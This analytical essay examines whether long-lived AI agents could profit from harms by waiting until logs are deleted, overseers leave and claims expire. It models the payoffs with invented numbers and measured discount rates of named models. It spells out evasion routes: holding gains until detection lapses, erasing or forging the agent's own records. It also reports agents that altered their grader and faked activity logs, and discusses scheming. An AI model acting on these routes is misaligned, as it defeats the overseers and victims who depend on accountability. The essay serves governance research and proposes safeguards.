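# Outlasting accountability as a strategy for long-horizon artificial agents

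## What does it mean to outlast accountability?

Outlasting accountability means benefiting from causing harm by surviving until the penalty becomes less likely or less severe. Human wrongdoers rarely have enough time to do this, though companies sometimes do. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out their own actions, might have more time than either if their operators keep them running while staff leave, files disappear and legal deadlines pass. Whether they could benefit this way depends partly on the agents and partly on how well institutions preserve knowledge of past harms.

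An invented case shows the pattern. At the start of 2028, a furniture maker puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing. The agent switches the gluing hall to a cheaper adhesive and buys no fans, although the data sheet it has on file recommends extra ventilation. The company saves $300,000 a year until the end of 2030, when the agent switches back to the old product because of a price change. By then the vapor has scarred the lungs of eleven workers, who notice nothing for years. A hospital doctor spots the cluster in 2037. The company deleted the last of the relevant logs in 2033, under its ordinary three-year rule, and the two managers who reviewed the agent's orders left in 2031 and 2034. In this invented country, injured workers have six years from their last exposure to sue, so their claims expired at the end of 2036. The company has kept the $900,000 it saved, and the agent still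 places the orders, with a bigger budget that it earned through those savings.

An agent can "gain" without enjoying anything. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, and a system that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its actions will tend to act differently when those change. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues for legal penalties on AI agents for this practical reason, without relying on claims about consciousness.

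### Four steps, and what time does to them

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. A plainer word for the forum is overseer, meaning any operator, auditor, regulator or court able to detect, judge or penalize an agent's conduct. The political scientist Johan Olsen gives a more practical list in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. Somebody has to establish the facts, assign causality and responsibility, apply a standard to the conduct, and have the means to impose a sanction.

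Accountability requires someone to detect the harm, trace it to its author, judge the conduct and penalize it, in that order. If each of these four steps works four times in five, and the failures are independent, a penalty follows only about 41% of the time.

Enforcement decay is the fall over time in the chance that overseers detect a past harm, trace it and penalize it. It runs through three channels. Records fade, because people delete them, lose them or can no longer interpret them. Overseers turn over, and take what they knew with them. Norms drift, which is to say that overseers' sense of the acceptable changes gradually without anyone deciding that it should. In the furniture factory the channels might work like this:

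| Step | Fading records | Turnover among overseers | Norm drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | No old air readings remain to set against the illness | Nobody remembers that the hall had no fans | Staff treat a cough as part of the job |
| Tracing | No log links the adhesive to the agent | Nobody knows which system placed the orders in 2028 | Little effect |
| Judging | No trace shows whether the agent used the data sheet | New managers cannot say what instructions the agent had | Buying on price alone looks like ordinary practice |
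| Penalizing | Workers cannot prove the full extent of their exposure | New managers see little reason to reopen an old matter | A warning seems enough |

Some harms are hard to detect even when they are recent. In *No Soul to Damn*, a law article on how to punish companies, Coffee (1981) observes that victims of price-fixing may never learn that they overpaid, and that people exposed to a toxic product usually do not know of the hazard. Physical evidence can last for decades and still be of little use. Pollution in a river, for example, rarely shows which firm caused it.

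Software makes the tracing harder. In a fictional story that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a household's AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents to speed up the internet connection. Together, the agents end up using a defense contractor's network without permission. When the FBI comes to the house three months later, some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company claims the one that approved the routing.

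A record can also be wrong from the first day. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent requests to Vendo, a purchasing agent from the startup Andon Labs. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. The journalists were there to notice these errors, but an investigator who found the records ten years later would probably believe them.

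Missing logs cause a different problem at the judging step, because they can hide why a harm occurred. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on whether the law of agency fits AI systems, points out that the same harmful output could result from too little testing, a risk the provider knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off. These causes look almost identical from outside. Courts generally treat calculation more harshly than carelessness, so whoever made a deliberate trade-off has the most to gain from missing logs.

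Turnover matters because much of what an organization knows about its agents was never logged. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an agent at work stores an instruction but not its purpose, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. The paper also cites a survey, run for a vendor of control tools, that it describes as rough. In that survey, 82% of organizations found agents running that nobody had approved. Those agents had no overseer even before any turnover, and only one in five organizations had a process for retiring agents.

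Norm drift can start with a run of good results. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, points to research on how routine interactions gradually weaken the boundaries at which an agent must ask for confirmation, so that its range of action widens without notice. A manager who has approved four hundred sensible orders may not open the data sheet attached to the next one. But standards can also tighten, as they did for asbestos, and then delay is a disadvantage to whoever caused the harm. Norm drift is the only one of the three channels whose direction can't be assumed.

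The claim in the furniture case expired because the legislature had set a limitation period, a time after which nobody can bring a claim or a prosecution. Accountability that would otherwise fade gradually then ends on a fixed date.

### Concealment and short-termism

Concealment is meant to prevent detection at any time. Coffee describes how the drug maker Richardson-Merrell suppressed adverse findings about its drug MER/29. By one estimate, a two-year delay in withdrawing the drug brought in another $7 million. The company had to keep the findings from people who would have acted on them at once.

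An agent can outlast accountability without hiding anything if the harm takes longer to appear than its overseers keep paying attention. In the furniture maker's case, the agent's logs were open to any auditor for three years and showed the data sheet next to the order, but nobody was ill yet and nobody looked.

In practice, concealment and outlasting accountability often mix, since hiding a harm for a few years buys time in which witnesses leave and claims expire. *Agents Aren’t Agents* warns that providers under pressure from liability may discard logs or split up their internal records. It can be hard to tell which strategy is at work, because a three-year deletion rule looks the same on paper whether somebody chose it to save storage or to lose evidence. AI agents can also conceal what they did by falsifying records, which doesn't require waiting. *Who Can Say No?* mentions agents that,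 while under evaluation in July, altered the program that graded them and faked their own activity logs.

Short-termism also differs in that the penalty arrives in full but the wrongdoer gives it little weight, because it is far off or will fall on somebody else. In Coffee's example, a middle manager who breaks the law runs a 40% risk that the authorities catch the company, while obeying it brings a 50% risk of being dismissed for missing a profit target. The company would not break the law at those odds, but the manager might, because a conviction of the company would hurt the manager less than dismissal.

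Economists express this kind of impatience as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which somebody values a later gain or loss less than a present one. Coffee notes that deferring a fine effectively reduces it unless the court charges interest. To an agent with a discount rate of zero, a penalty in 2037 matters exactly as much as one in 2028, so short-termism gives it no reason to cause the harm. Outlasting accountability still might, because the delay has also made the penalty unlikely. Charging interest on late fines would correct the manager's incentives, but not the patient agent's if the fine never comes. The exact conditions under which waiting benefits an agent need some algebra, but the strategy clearly favors agents that can wait.

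### Who is doing the waiting?

Three explanations fit the facts of the furniture case. The agent may have planned it, leaving the fans off the order after comparing the years that lung disease takes to appear with the three years for which the company kept logs. Or perhaps nobody planned it, and the company benefited because the agent minimized the cost of each chair without counting illness in 2037. Or the owner may have known about the vapor and given the job to an agent, with a vague instruction and a short retention period for its logs, because a human buyer might have refused or kept a copy of the emails.

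Only the first story requires an AI system with foresight and patience, and it most resembles what people fear from AI. The unplanned version requires much less capable technology, and competition could even produce it. Arbel and colleagues argue that markets would weed out AI-run companies that squander their resources, leaving those with coherent aims. By the same reasoning, markets could favor companies whose harms surface late over those whose harms surface early, even if no system in them had considered the timing.

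The owner's version has a precedent in research on organizations. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions under which nobody can answer for an AI system. It draws on earlier work by Vesa and Tienari, who argue that organizations exploit the absence of accountability as a strategic resource. Such an owner would respond to a threat of prison, while a planning agent might respond to a threat to its budget. If nobody planned the harm, somebody needs to add the missing cost to the figures. In the furniture case, no evidence remains after 2033 to show which of these remedies was right.

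### Agents and companies that last

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps its memory, resources and aims across many tasks and over months or years. Ding and colleagues explain that developers have usually built and tested agents that receive a task, act, and then reset, so nothing learned in one task can shape the next. They study what they call the always-on agent, which must keep an identity that survives restarts, hold lasting records of its own that it can change, and be able to use those records in later actions. An agent that runs only once a day still qualifies if it reads its old notes, but running without pause is not enough if the agent clears its memory after every request.

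The strategy also requires stable aims. An agent that remembers 2028 perfectly but has since acquired different goals has no stake in how the harm from 2028 turns out. How far present agents meet these conditions is an empirical question.

Ding and colleagues add an obligation they call temporal accountability, which applies to any such agent whose records have consequences. The agent should leave a trail showing what information it had at each moment and why it acted, and its operators should be able to find and correct records that later prove false. Research on these capabilities has been slow to develop. In their collection of 435 works, the share dealing with at least one of forgetting, auditing or undoing an agent's stored records rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, but the share dealing with undoing stayed below 10%.

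An AI-run organization is a company or other body whose decisions are mostly made by AI systems, whoever legally owns it. Small ones exist. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent named Luna in effect acts as chief executive, deciding what to stock and charge. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs runs its shops and cafés with a lead agent and sub-agents for tasks such as procurement, and Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs, however, is their legal employer. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that another startup, Skyfall AI, plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it.

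A court could therefore still reach the human-owned company behind Luna. Arbel and colleagues want to make such a link to human owners compulsory. Their proposed "A-corp" would be a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate tracing it to an owner. They also note that an owner may be out of reach because they are abroad, dead, hard to find, or judgment-proof, which means they have too few reachable assets to pay what a court could order. Each of these becomes more likely over time.

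### Penalties for people who age

The eighteenth-century judge Lord Thurlow said that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked," and Coffee took his title from that line. Five hundred years earlier, Pope Innocent IV had stopped church courts from excommunicating corporations, on the ground that a corporation has no soul.

Most of what keeps people honest depends on their having one limited life. Prison takes years from it, and a ruined career hurts because there is seldom time to build another. Shame works only on someone who can feel it and whose neighbors know who they are. The stigma of conviction can be a severe additional penalty for a middle-class offender, but Coffee thinks it matters much less to a company. He also remarks that managers have shorter time horizons than their firms, if only because managers eventually die.

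*Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a seller who asks an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as well maintained. A human agent refuses, thinking of the license, the lawsuit and the insurance. An AI agent without safety rules drafts the false description because it has no license or livelihood to lose. Rules against fraud can make an AI agent refuse too, but that restraint comes from whoever wrote the rules and lasts only as long as they maintain them.

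Legal duties fall on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so telling them to obey the law is at present a bit like telling cows to, as O'Keefe (2025) puts it in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* He would have the law impose duties on them directly. Courts would still have to choose whom to punish, and Arbel and colleagues show how hard that is by imagining twins who are content so long as either one prospers. One twin can confess to everything and give her property to the other, so punishing her achieves nothing. The same could be true of copies of an AI agent that share a goal. A court might shut down the copy that ordered the adhesive, while another copy kept the savings and continued to pursue the goal.

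Persistence can also make an agent easier to hold to account than a human manager, provided that somebody else controls its records and can still identify it. A persistent agent cannot retire or die before a trial, and it may be the best witness available. O'Keefe expects agents soon to have memories that do not decay, though he also lists agents that erase their own memory.

### Where the question comes from

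Little research addresses this question directly. Law and economics has a theory of deterrence and of why legal claims expire, criminology has studies of companies that reoffend, and AI governance has research on logs, oversight and the identity of agents. The closest existing idea is diachronic erosion, Nguyen and colleagues' term for the decay of accountability as developers pass a system to others, the model changes and standards lag behind. One researcher they interviewed asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been learning on its own for six months after deployment.

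Nguyen and colleagues sorted 315 passages from fifteen papers by the condition each one described, and only eight concerned this erosion. In their interviews with AI professionals, 13 of 248 passages did, about twice the share, though these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues treat the erosion as something that happens to a system and the people around it. They discuss organizations that profit from unaccountability, but not an agent that could profit by waiting for it.

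## When does waiting make a harm profitable?

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. With probability p they are punished and keep the gain, B, minus the penalty, F. Otherwise they keep all of B. For a risk-neutral offender, the offense is profitable when B exceeds pF.

B is the gain over the best lawful alternative, so in the furniture case it is the $900,000 the agent saved by using the cheaper adhesive. F is everything the offender loses, converted into money. For instance, Becker values a prison sentence as the prisoner's discounted lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on freedom. For an AI agent, F might be a smaller budget or a shutdown.

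Becker's p is a single probability that leaves out timing. To show what waiting does, we have to split p into a separate probability for each year after the harm.

### Adding up the yearly chances

The model below is a simple illustration with invented numbers. It needs these symbols:

- h is the yearly chance, right after the harm, that overseers detect it, trace it, judge it and impose the penalty.
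- d is the rate of enforcement decay. After t years the yearly chance has fallen to h × exp(−dt), where exp means the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power in the brackets.
- B is the gain, which the agent receives at once, and F is the penalty, which it pays at most once.
- r is the agent's discount rate. A loss t years away counts for exp(−rt) of its full size.

The yearly chance of the agent being held accountable starts at h and shrinks at a constant proportional rate d, so its sum over the whole future is finite and equals h/d. This sum isn't a probability, because it also counts years after the agent has already been held accountable. To escape altogether, the agent has to escape in every short stretch of time. Multiplying the chances of escape in each stretch gives exp(−h/d), so the chance of ever being held accountable is 1 − exp(−h/d).

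Let h be 5% a year and the penalty 3B, or $2.7 million for the furniture maker. If d is 0.05, the yearly chance of paying the penalty halves about every 14 years, and the chance of ever paying it is 63%. An agent that does not discount expects to lose 1.9B, or $1.7 million, to gain $900,000, so the penalty deters it. An agent that discounts at 10% a year has the same 63% chance of paying, but it gives little weight to the risk in later years. Its expected loss is about 0.8B, which is less than the gain of B, so it goes ahead.

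With d at 0.25 the yearly chance halves in under three years. The chance of ever paying falls to 18%, the expected loss to about 0.5B, and even the patient agent profits. Other discount rates fill in the picture:

| Enforcement decay | Chance of ever paying | Expected loss, no discounting | Discounting at 1% | Discounting at 5% | Discounting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 100% | 3.0B | 2.5B | 1.5B | 1.0B |
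| Slow (d = 0.05) | 63% | 1.9B | 1.6B | 1.1B | 0.8B |
| Fast (d = 0.25) | 18% | 0.5B | 0.5B | 0.5B | 0.4B |

Patience alone therefore strengthens deterrence. When enforcement doesn't decay, an agent that lasts forever and never discounts is certain to incur the full penalty, while one that discounts at 10% only breaks even. Enforcement decay undoes this effect, and when the decay is fast, patience hardly changes the result. With these values of h and F, the patient agent breaks even at a decay rate of about 0.12, which halves the yearly chance of enforcement every five or six years.

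A decay rate as high as 0.25 a year can result from several smaller losses. Suppose a penalty requires a surviving record, an overseer who understands it and a willingness to act. If these conditions are independent and their probabilities decay at rates of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 a year, the probability that all three hold decays at 0.25. With any one of these losses alone, the patient agent would still be deterred.

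A bigger penalty could make up for the decay. A risk-neutral offender responds only to p times F, so at an 18% chance a penalty of 5.5B would still deter. Becker pointed out that combining a lower probability with a harsher punishment also saves money on police and courts, but that judges or juries may then be unwilling to convict. And if the company or agent can pay only 2B, the rest of a 5.5B penalty can't be collected.

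People don't seem to be indifferent to risk. Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich that, for seven felonies in the United States, the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of the punishment did. In his theory, this implies that offenders like risk. The result may not carry over to an AI agent, whose attitude to risk depends on its training and could be close to neutral.

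The model also assumes that detection is most likely at the beginning, which isn't true of slow harms such as the lung disease in the furniture factory. For those, the outcome depends on whether the damage becomes visible before the evidence disappears.

A limitation period can make a harm profitable even if nobody forgets anything. If the yearly chance of being penalized stays at 5% and then drops to zero after six years, the chance of ever being penalized is 26%, and the patient agent expects to lose only 0.8B. The legal scholar Yair Listokin has defended such deadlines by arguing that offenders heavily discount distant punishments anyway, but a patient agent would not.

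### Leaving a gain untouched

One clear advantage of patience is that an agent can leave a gain untouched until it is safe to use. An embezzler who buys a large house right away invites questions, but a human embezzler who waits has fewer years left to enjoy it. After 20 years, a gain keeps 82% of its value for an agent with a discount rate of 1%, but only 14% for one with a rate of 10%.

Suppose the decay rate is again the slow 0.05, and overseers can only notice the harm once the agent starts using the gain. An agent that doesn't discount and uses the gain at once loses 0.9B on balance. If it waits 20 years, the yearly chance of a penalty has dropped from 5% to 1.8% by the time overseers can notice the harm. The chance of ever being penalized is then 31%, the expected penalty is just over 0.9B, and the harm yields a small profit. The agent breaks even if it waits about 18 years, and its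 profit grows with longer waits.

At a discount rate of 1%, waiting 20 years turns a loss of about 0.6B into a gain of about 0.2B. An agent that discounts at 10% gets 0.2B if it uses the gain immediately, but less than 0.1B if it waits. So under the same slow decay, a patient agent that is deterred when it must act at once may not be deterred when it can wait.

An agent can't set every gain aside for later. The furniture maker's savings showed up in each year's accounts, and the agent got a bigger budget because of them. Stolen money, unused computing credit or a hidden copy of valuable data would be easier to keep, though passwords expire and data loses its value. Money in an interest-bearing account is even better, since the interest makes up for some or all of the discounting. An offender can also profit by using the gain early and paying late, and DuPont's chemical pollution provides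 real figures for a version of that calculation.

The agent must also survive the wait. If its operator has a 10% chance of shutting it down each year, a gain it plans to use in 20 years is worth about 12% of its face value, even to a perfectly patient agent. A high risk of replacement therefore has the same effect as a high discount rate. Many AI agents could in principle run for decades, but an agent that its operator is likely to replace next spring has little reason to save for later.

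### When detection improves with time

Overseers sometimes get better at finding old harms. DNA tests have solved crimes that the police could not solve when they stored the samples, and stronger AI models may find things in old logs that auditors once missed. In the model, the yearly chance of being caught then rises and the sum of the chances grows without limit, so an agent that lasts long enough will be held accountable.

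Suppose the yearly chance of having to pay starts at 1% and grows by 5% a year. The chance that the agent has paid is then 29% after 20 years, 72% after 40 and 98% after 60. If it doesn't discount, it expects to lose the full 3B, but if it discounts at 10% a year, it expects to lose only 0.4B and goes ahead. A long life is a disadvantage in this case, because a human offender who dies after 20 years, or a company that its owners dissolve by then, faces only the 29% chance and comes out ahead on average.

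Setting the gain aside to use later doesn't help the agent here either, because it moves the risky moment to a time when overseers have better tools. But those tools only work if the evidence still exists. If records are deleted after three years, a harm that would otherwise become riskier for the agent every year can become safe for it once they are gone.

An agent planning decades ahead won't know how well future overseers will detect old harms. A patient agent profits at the fast decay rate of 0.25, but a 19% probability of the opposite case, in which detection improves and the agent is certain to be penalized eventually, is enough to deter it. Keeping old records could therefore help deter an agent before anyone invents a better way to read them, provided the agent takes that possibility seriously.

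### Reputation when memories are short

The example so far has the agent causing a single harm, but a real purchasing agent places thousands of orders, and people can check its record before deciding whether to trust it with the next one. Game theorists study this with reputation models, in which a patient, long-lived player, usually a firm, deals once with each of a series of short-lived players, usually customers. The firm is either honest and always behaves well, or opportunistic and behaves well only when it benefits from doing so. Customers can't see which type they face. The firm's reputation is the probability they assign to its being honest, given its record.

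An AI agent could take the place of the firm, and a series of managers or auditors could take the place of the customers. The punishment in these models is a loss of trust, which can lead to a smaller order or a tighter spending limit.

Reputation works well when every customer sees a firm's whole record. Fudenberg and Levine gave the classic argument in 1989. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is honest, and trust it only if they think good conduct is at least 50% likely. Each time they expect bad conduct and see good conduct instead, their belief that the firm is honest at least doubles. After six such surprises it is at least 64%, so they trust the firm. For a patient firm, even an opportunistic one, lasting trust is worth more than the profit lost in those six periods.

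Records are rarely complete. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz model a firm whose customers each see only its last K actions, where K is a fixed number. A firm that cheats once can clear its record by behaving well K times in a row. Customers in the model grant trust gradually, and some keep trusting a firm they know is opportunistic, because it still has reason to behave until its record looks clean to later customers. Those later customers bear the loss because they can't see the old offense.

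In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, Liu (2011) finds a similar cycle when customers must pay to see further back. The opportunistic firm builds its reputation until even the customers who bought the most information would not find its last offense. It then exploits their trust and starts again. In a 2006 working paper with the same title, Liu calls this reputation renewal and finds it in every equilibrium of a wide class of such games. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody would do better by changing only their own.) The customers randomly vary how much history they buy, like an auditor who checks a different length of history each time. The firm can still wait until its last offense is too old for even the longest check to find.

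*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2024, first circulated in 2022) shows that longer memories can make conduct worse, contrary to what these cycles would suggest. In its example, a seller of customized goods can cheat by sending a standard product, which cuts costs. Buyers keep the whole order if they trust the seller and return part of it if they don't. Each buyer sees how many times the seller cheated in the last K periods, but not when.

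A longer memory lets more buyers see any one offense, but each of them has less reason to act on it. Suppose buyers can see the last K periods and keep an order only if they are at least 80% sure of getting the customized product. If K is 10 and the seller cheats once every ten periods, each buyer sees one offense in ten and concludes that the chance of being cheated now is about 10%. The buyer keeps the order, so the seller loses nothing by cheating and can continue. If K is 3 and the seller cheats every third period, the chance is about 33%, so buyers send the goods back and cheating is no longer profitable.

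When K is below a cutoff, the opportunistic seller behaves well in every equilibrium, except in a few periods at the start and some in the distant future that hardly affect anyone's payoff. Even above the cutoff, a patient seller can secure nearly the payoff of permanent good conduct by behaving well throughout, as long as buyers can see at least one past action.

The seller in Pei's example doesn't go through the cycles that Liu and Skrzypacz describe, because good conduct costs it less when buyers trust it. Customizing a product costs the seller less if the buyer keeps it, since returned custom goods sell for a low price. A seller willing to pay the higher cost of rebuilding trust would also pay the lower cost of keeping it, so it has no reason to exploit its reputation and earn it back later. The models with cycles assume that trust doesn't make good conduct any cheaper.

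The right assumption for an AI agent depends on its job. A trusted purchasing agent may get better terms from suppliers and fewer interruptions from managers, which makes careful buying easier. But if trust mainly means that nobody checks the orders, careful buying is just as hard as before while cheating becomes easier, and the cycles look more likely.

Pei's result also requires that the next person who looks can recognize the bad action immediately, which was not true of the adhesive orders. If a harm takes longer to surface than the record lasts, no overseer sees it while the action is still on record. A short record can therefore deter an agent from making late deliveries while leaving slow poisoning unpunished.

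*Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a doctoral dissertation, models overseers whose memory fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point. They look at past periods at random and are less likely to pick older ones. If their memory fades faster than a fairly lax threshold, the long-lived player always does what benefits it most at the moment. Buyers in Pei's model are certain to see the most recent actions, whereas people who rely on word of mouth may miss even those. A short but reliable review of an AI agent's recent work could be more useful than a vague impression of its whole history.

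### When the agent can erase its record

In all these models, the firm can't erase its record before it expires. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) instead lets an opportunistic firm erase any action right after taking it, and erasing costs less than behaving well. Pei's example is online sellers, some of whom bribe customers or threaten to sue them to get bad reviews deleted. Customers see the remaining actions but don't know how many are missing or how long the firm has been in business.

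Pei cites research finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive, although far more buyers complain to customer service than leave negative reviews. That fits his model, but it doesn't prove that sellers erase many reviews, since buyers may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

If firms live long enough, the power to erase removes nearly all the benefit an opportunist could get from a good reputation, even when opportunists are rare. An opportunistic firm with a long clean record earns more than an honest one would, but building that record takes so long that the firm's payoff over its whole life is close to what it would get if nobody ever trusted it.

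When firms last longer, short records become less trustworthy, and honest newcomers need a longer run of good conduct to prove themselves. Consider an invented example, simpler than Pei's model, in which nine firms in ten are honest and the rest always cheat and erase everything, so their records stay empty. If 10% of firms leave the market in each period and new ones replace them, one honest firm in ten is new and has an empty record too. Of all the firms with empty records, 47% are then honest. If firms last ten times as long, only one honest firm in a hundred is new, and the figure drops to 8%.

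An opportunist will build its record only up to a point. It can always cheat and erase the evidence, which leaves its record unchanged, so it behaves well only if each addition to the record increases trust enough. Trust can't rise above 100%, which limits the number of additions worth making. When firms are very long-lived, suspicious customers require a longer record than an opportunist would build. The opportunist then has to cheat openly at the start with some probability, after which nobody will trust it again. This improves the reputation of firms that don't cheat openly, but the opportunist earns almost nothing on average.

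In models where nobody can erase records, patience and a high chance of survival have the same effect, and economists combine them in a single discount factor. When records can be erased, the two have different effects. At any level of patience, reputation fails once the expected lifespan is long enough. Customers lose little if opportunists are rare, because most of the firms they meet are honest. Most of the loss falls on the honest firms, which have trouble convincing anyone of their honesty even though they always behave well.

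Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem. In the first version of the paper, Pei lets honest firms commit to any rule for how much of their record to show, such as half of it. If firms live long enough, no rule gives the opportunist a higher payoff than it would get if customers saw nothing. That payoff is close to zero when too few firms are honest for customers to trust one they know nothing about.

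The failure depends on customers not knowing the firm's age. If they knew that a firm had made 400 sales but could see only 380, they would know it was dishonest, since honest firms never erase. A tamper-proof count of an agent's actions might therefore expose deletions without a full log, although it wouldn't show what the missing actions were.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The models' succession of short-lived overseers fits companies well. Managers change jobs, auditors rotate, and a three-year deletion rule limits K. But overseers inside a company usually know when it installed an agent, and the models assume they don't. That assumption is more realistic in an online market, where an agent with a bad history could open a new account and pass for a beginner.

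Whether an agent can erase its record depends on who controls the logs. An agent with permission to edit its own logs can delete an entry with almost no effort. If the company copies every entry to a system that the agent can't reach, erasing becomes harder than behaving well. Pei shows that the opportunist then stops erasing and a good record becomes valuable again. His model leaves out forgery because he thinks sellers can more easily persuade customers to stay silent than to lie. AI agents may not face that obstacle, since some have faked their activity logs under evaluation. Pei notes that if the opportunist could easily rewrite a bad action as a good one, it would never behave well.

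The honest and opportunistic types are harder to apply to AI agents. In the models, a firm's type never changes, so good conduct in the past is evidence about the future. But an operator can replace the AI model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name, memory and record, which makes the record a much weaker guide to what the agent will do next. Running many copies of the same model makes records more informative. If a hundred companies run it with similar instructions, an offense at one is evidence about the other ninety-nine, and a company with no records of its own can learn from the rest. Forgetting would protect such an agent only if many companies forgot at the same time.

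In Pei's models the long-lived player also leaves the game at a fixed rate, regardless of its behavior. An operator, however, can switch off an AI agent it no longer trusts, which is a much harsher penalty than a few lost orders and should make the agent more careful. But operators also replace agents that have done nothing wrong, because a newer model is cheaper or better. An agent that expects to be replaced within a year whatever it does has little reason to build a reputation.

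## Are today's AI agents patient and persistent enough to do this?

An agent that plans to outlast its overseers needs a goal that extends beyond its current task and a discount rate low enough to make waiting worthwhile. It also has to remember what it did, keep running longer than anyone watches it, and keep what it gained. Today's AI models can make patient choices, and agents built on them can carry notes from one session to the next. Survival is their weak point, because a developer may retire a model before its supervisors change jobs. But a company can outlive the models it uses, and a few experimental agents already run on systems that nobody can easily switch off.

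### Aims that reach beyond the task

The furniture maker's agent could have planned around a disease that a doctor would notice in 2037 only if it cared in 2028 about its position in 2037. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce such a goal. The argument depends on what Carlsmith calls an episode, the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about results. If a developer scores each of a model's actions by what happens in the next ten minutes, later events have no direct effect on the training, so a model that cares about them has a "beyond-episode" goal.

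Long-term goals could arise because goals don't have time limits unless somebody adds them. A model that gets five minutes for each math problem may still care whether anyone solves the problem after its time runs out. While its goals are forming, a model may also measure time in words processed or steps taken, so a limit of 100 clicks doesn't teach it to disregard what happens next year. Some developers will also want models to have long-term goals, because a company that buys a purchasing agent cares about its profits over years.

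But training also penalizes long-term goals whenever they lower the model's score. In Carlsmith's example, the math model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. It scores badly, and training weakens whatever produced the letter. Developers can also penalize such goals deliberately, for example by offering a model that likes gold coins a choice between some coins now and more after the episode, and correcting it when it waits. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might take the early coins just to keep developers from changing that goal.

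Experiments with very simple agents suggest that the training method affects whether an agent gives up reward now for more reward later. Carlsmith describes 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could, each day, take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with one common method learned to take the point, but some trained with another, Q-learning, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though that method doesn't count rewards on later days. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent's aims stop at the end of the day just because the training treats each day as a separate episode.

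Carlsmith estimated an overall 25% chance that a capable, goal-directed model trained with the standard methods of 2023 would perform well partly in order to gain power later. This is a personal judgment about a somewhat different strategy. Both strategies require a goal that lasts through the wait, but Carlsmith's schemer behaves well until supervision weakens and then acts, whereas an agent that outlasts accountability acts first and then waits.

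In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in many pairs of possible outcomes. Larger models had more consistent preferences. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which is the attitude an agent would need to protect a long-term goal. But the questions were hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues say the answers don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

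An agent can also get a long-term aim from its operator's instructions rather than from training. An instruction such as "Keep costs as low as possible over the next ten years" extends well beyond any single order. The open question is whether agents have long-term aims that their operators didn't give them.

### How patient are the models?

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured the patience of 16 language models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the five-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $111 to $250. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

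The rates ran from 3.8% to 11.4%, and 14 of the 16 were below 8%. Nearly all the models chose consistently. In a further test with six of the models, adding a user's name to the prompt barely changed the rate for any of the 36 names tried.

The table applies these rates to the model from the previous section. It assumes the slow enforcement decay of 0.05, a first-year chance of punishment of about 5%, and a penalty of 3B, where B is the gain. The last column gives the expected discounted penalty for an agent that uses the gain at once. An expected discounted penalty above 1B deters the agent.

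| Model | Yearly discount rate | Value today of $100 in 20 years | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $47 | 1.22B |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $38 | 1.11B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | $34 | 1.07B |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | $26 | 0.97B |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $10 | 0.74B |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $10 | 0.74B |

The break-even discount rate is about 6.3%. Nine of the 16 models are more patient than that, so the penalty would deter them from a harm whose gain they had to use immediately. The other seven would go ahead out of ordinary short-termism. But the nine patient models could still profit by leaving the gain untouched. At GPT-5 mini's rate, an agent that is sure to survive breaks even after waiting five to six years, and waiting 20 years turns a loss of 0.2B into a profit of 0.2B.

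Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after one to 60 months, to find the delayed amount each model valued equally with $1,000 now. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of delayed money falls steeply at first and then more slowly, rather than a constant yearly discount rate. This pattern was clearer in larger models. People tend to discount in the same way.

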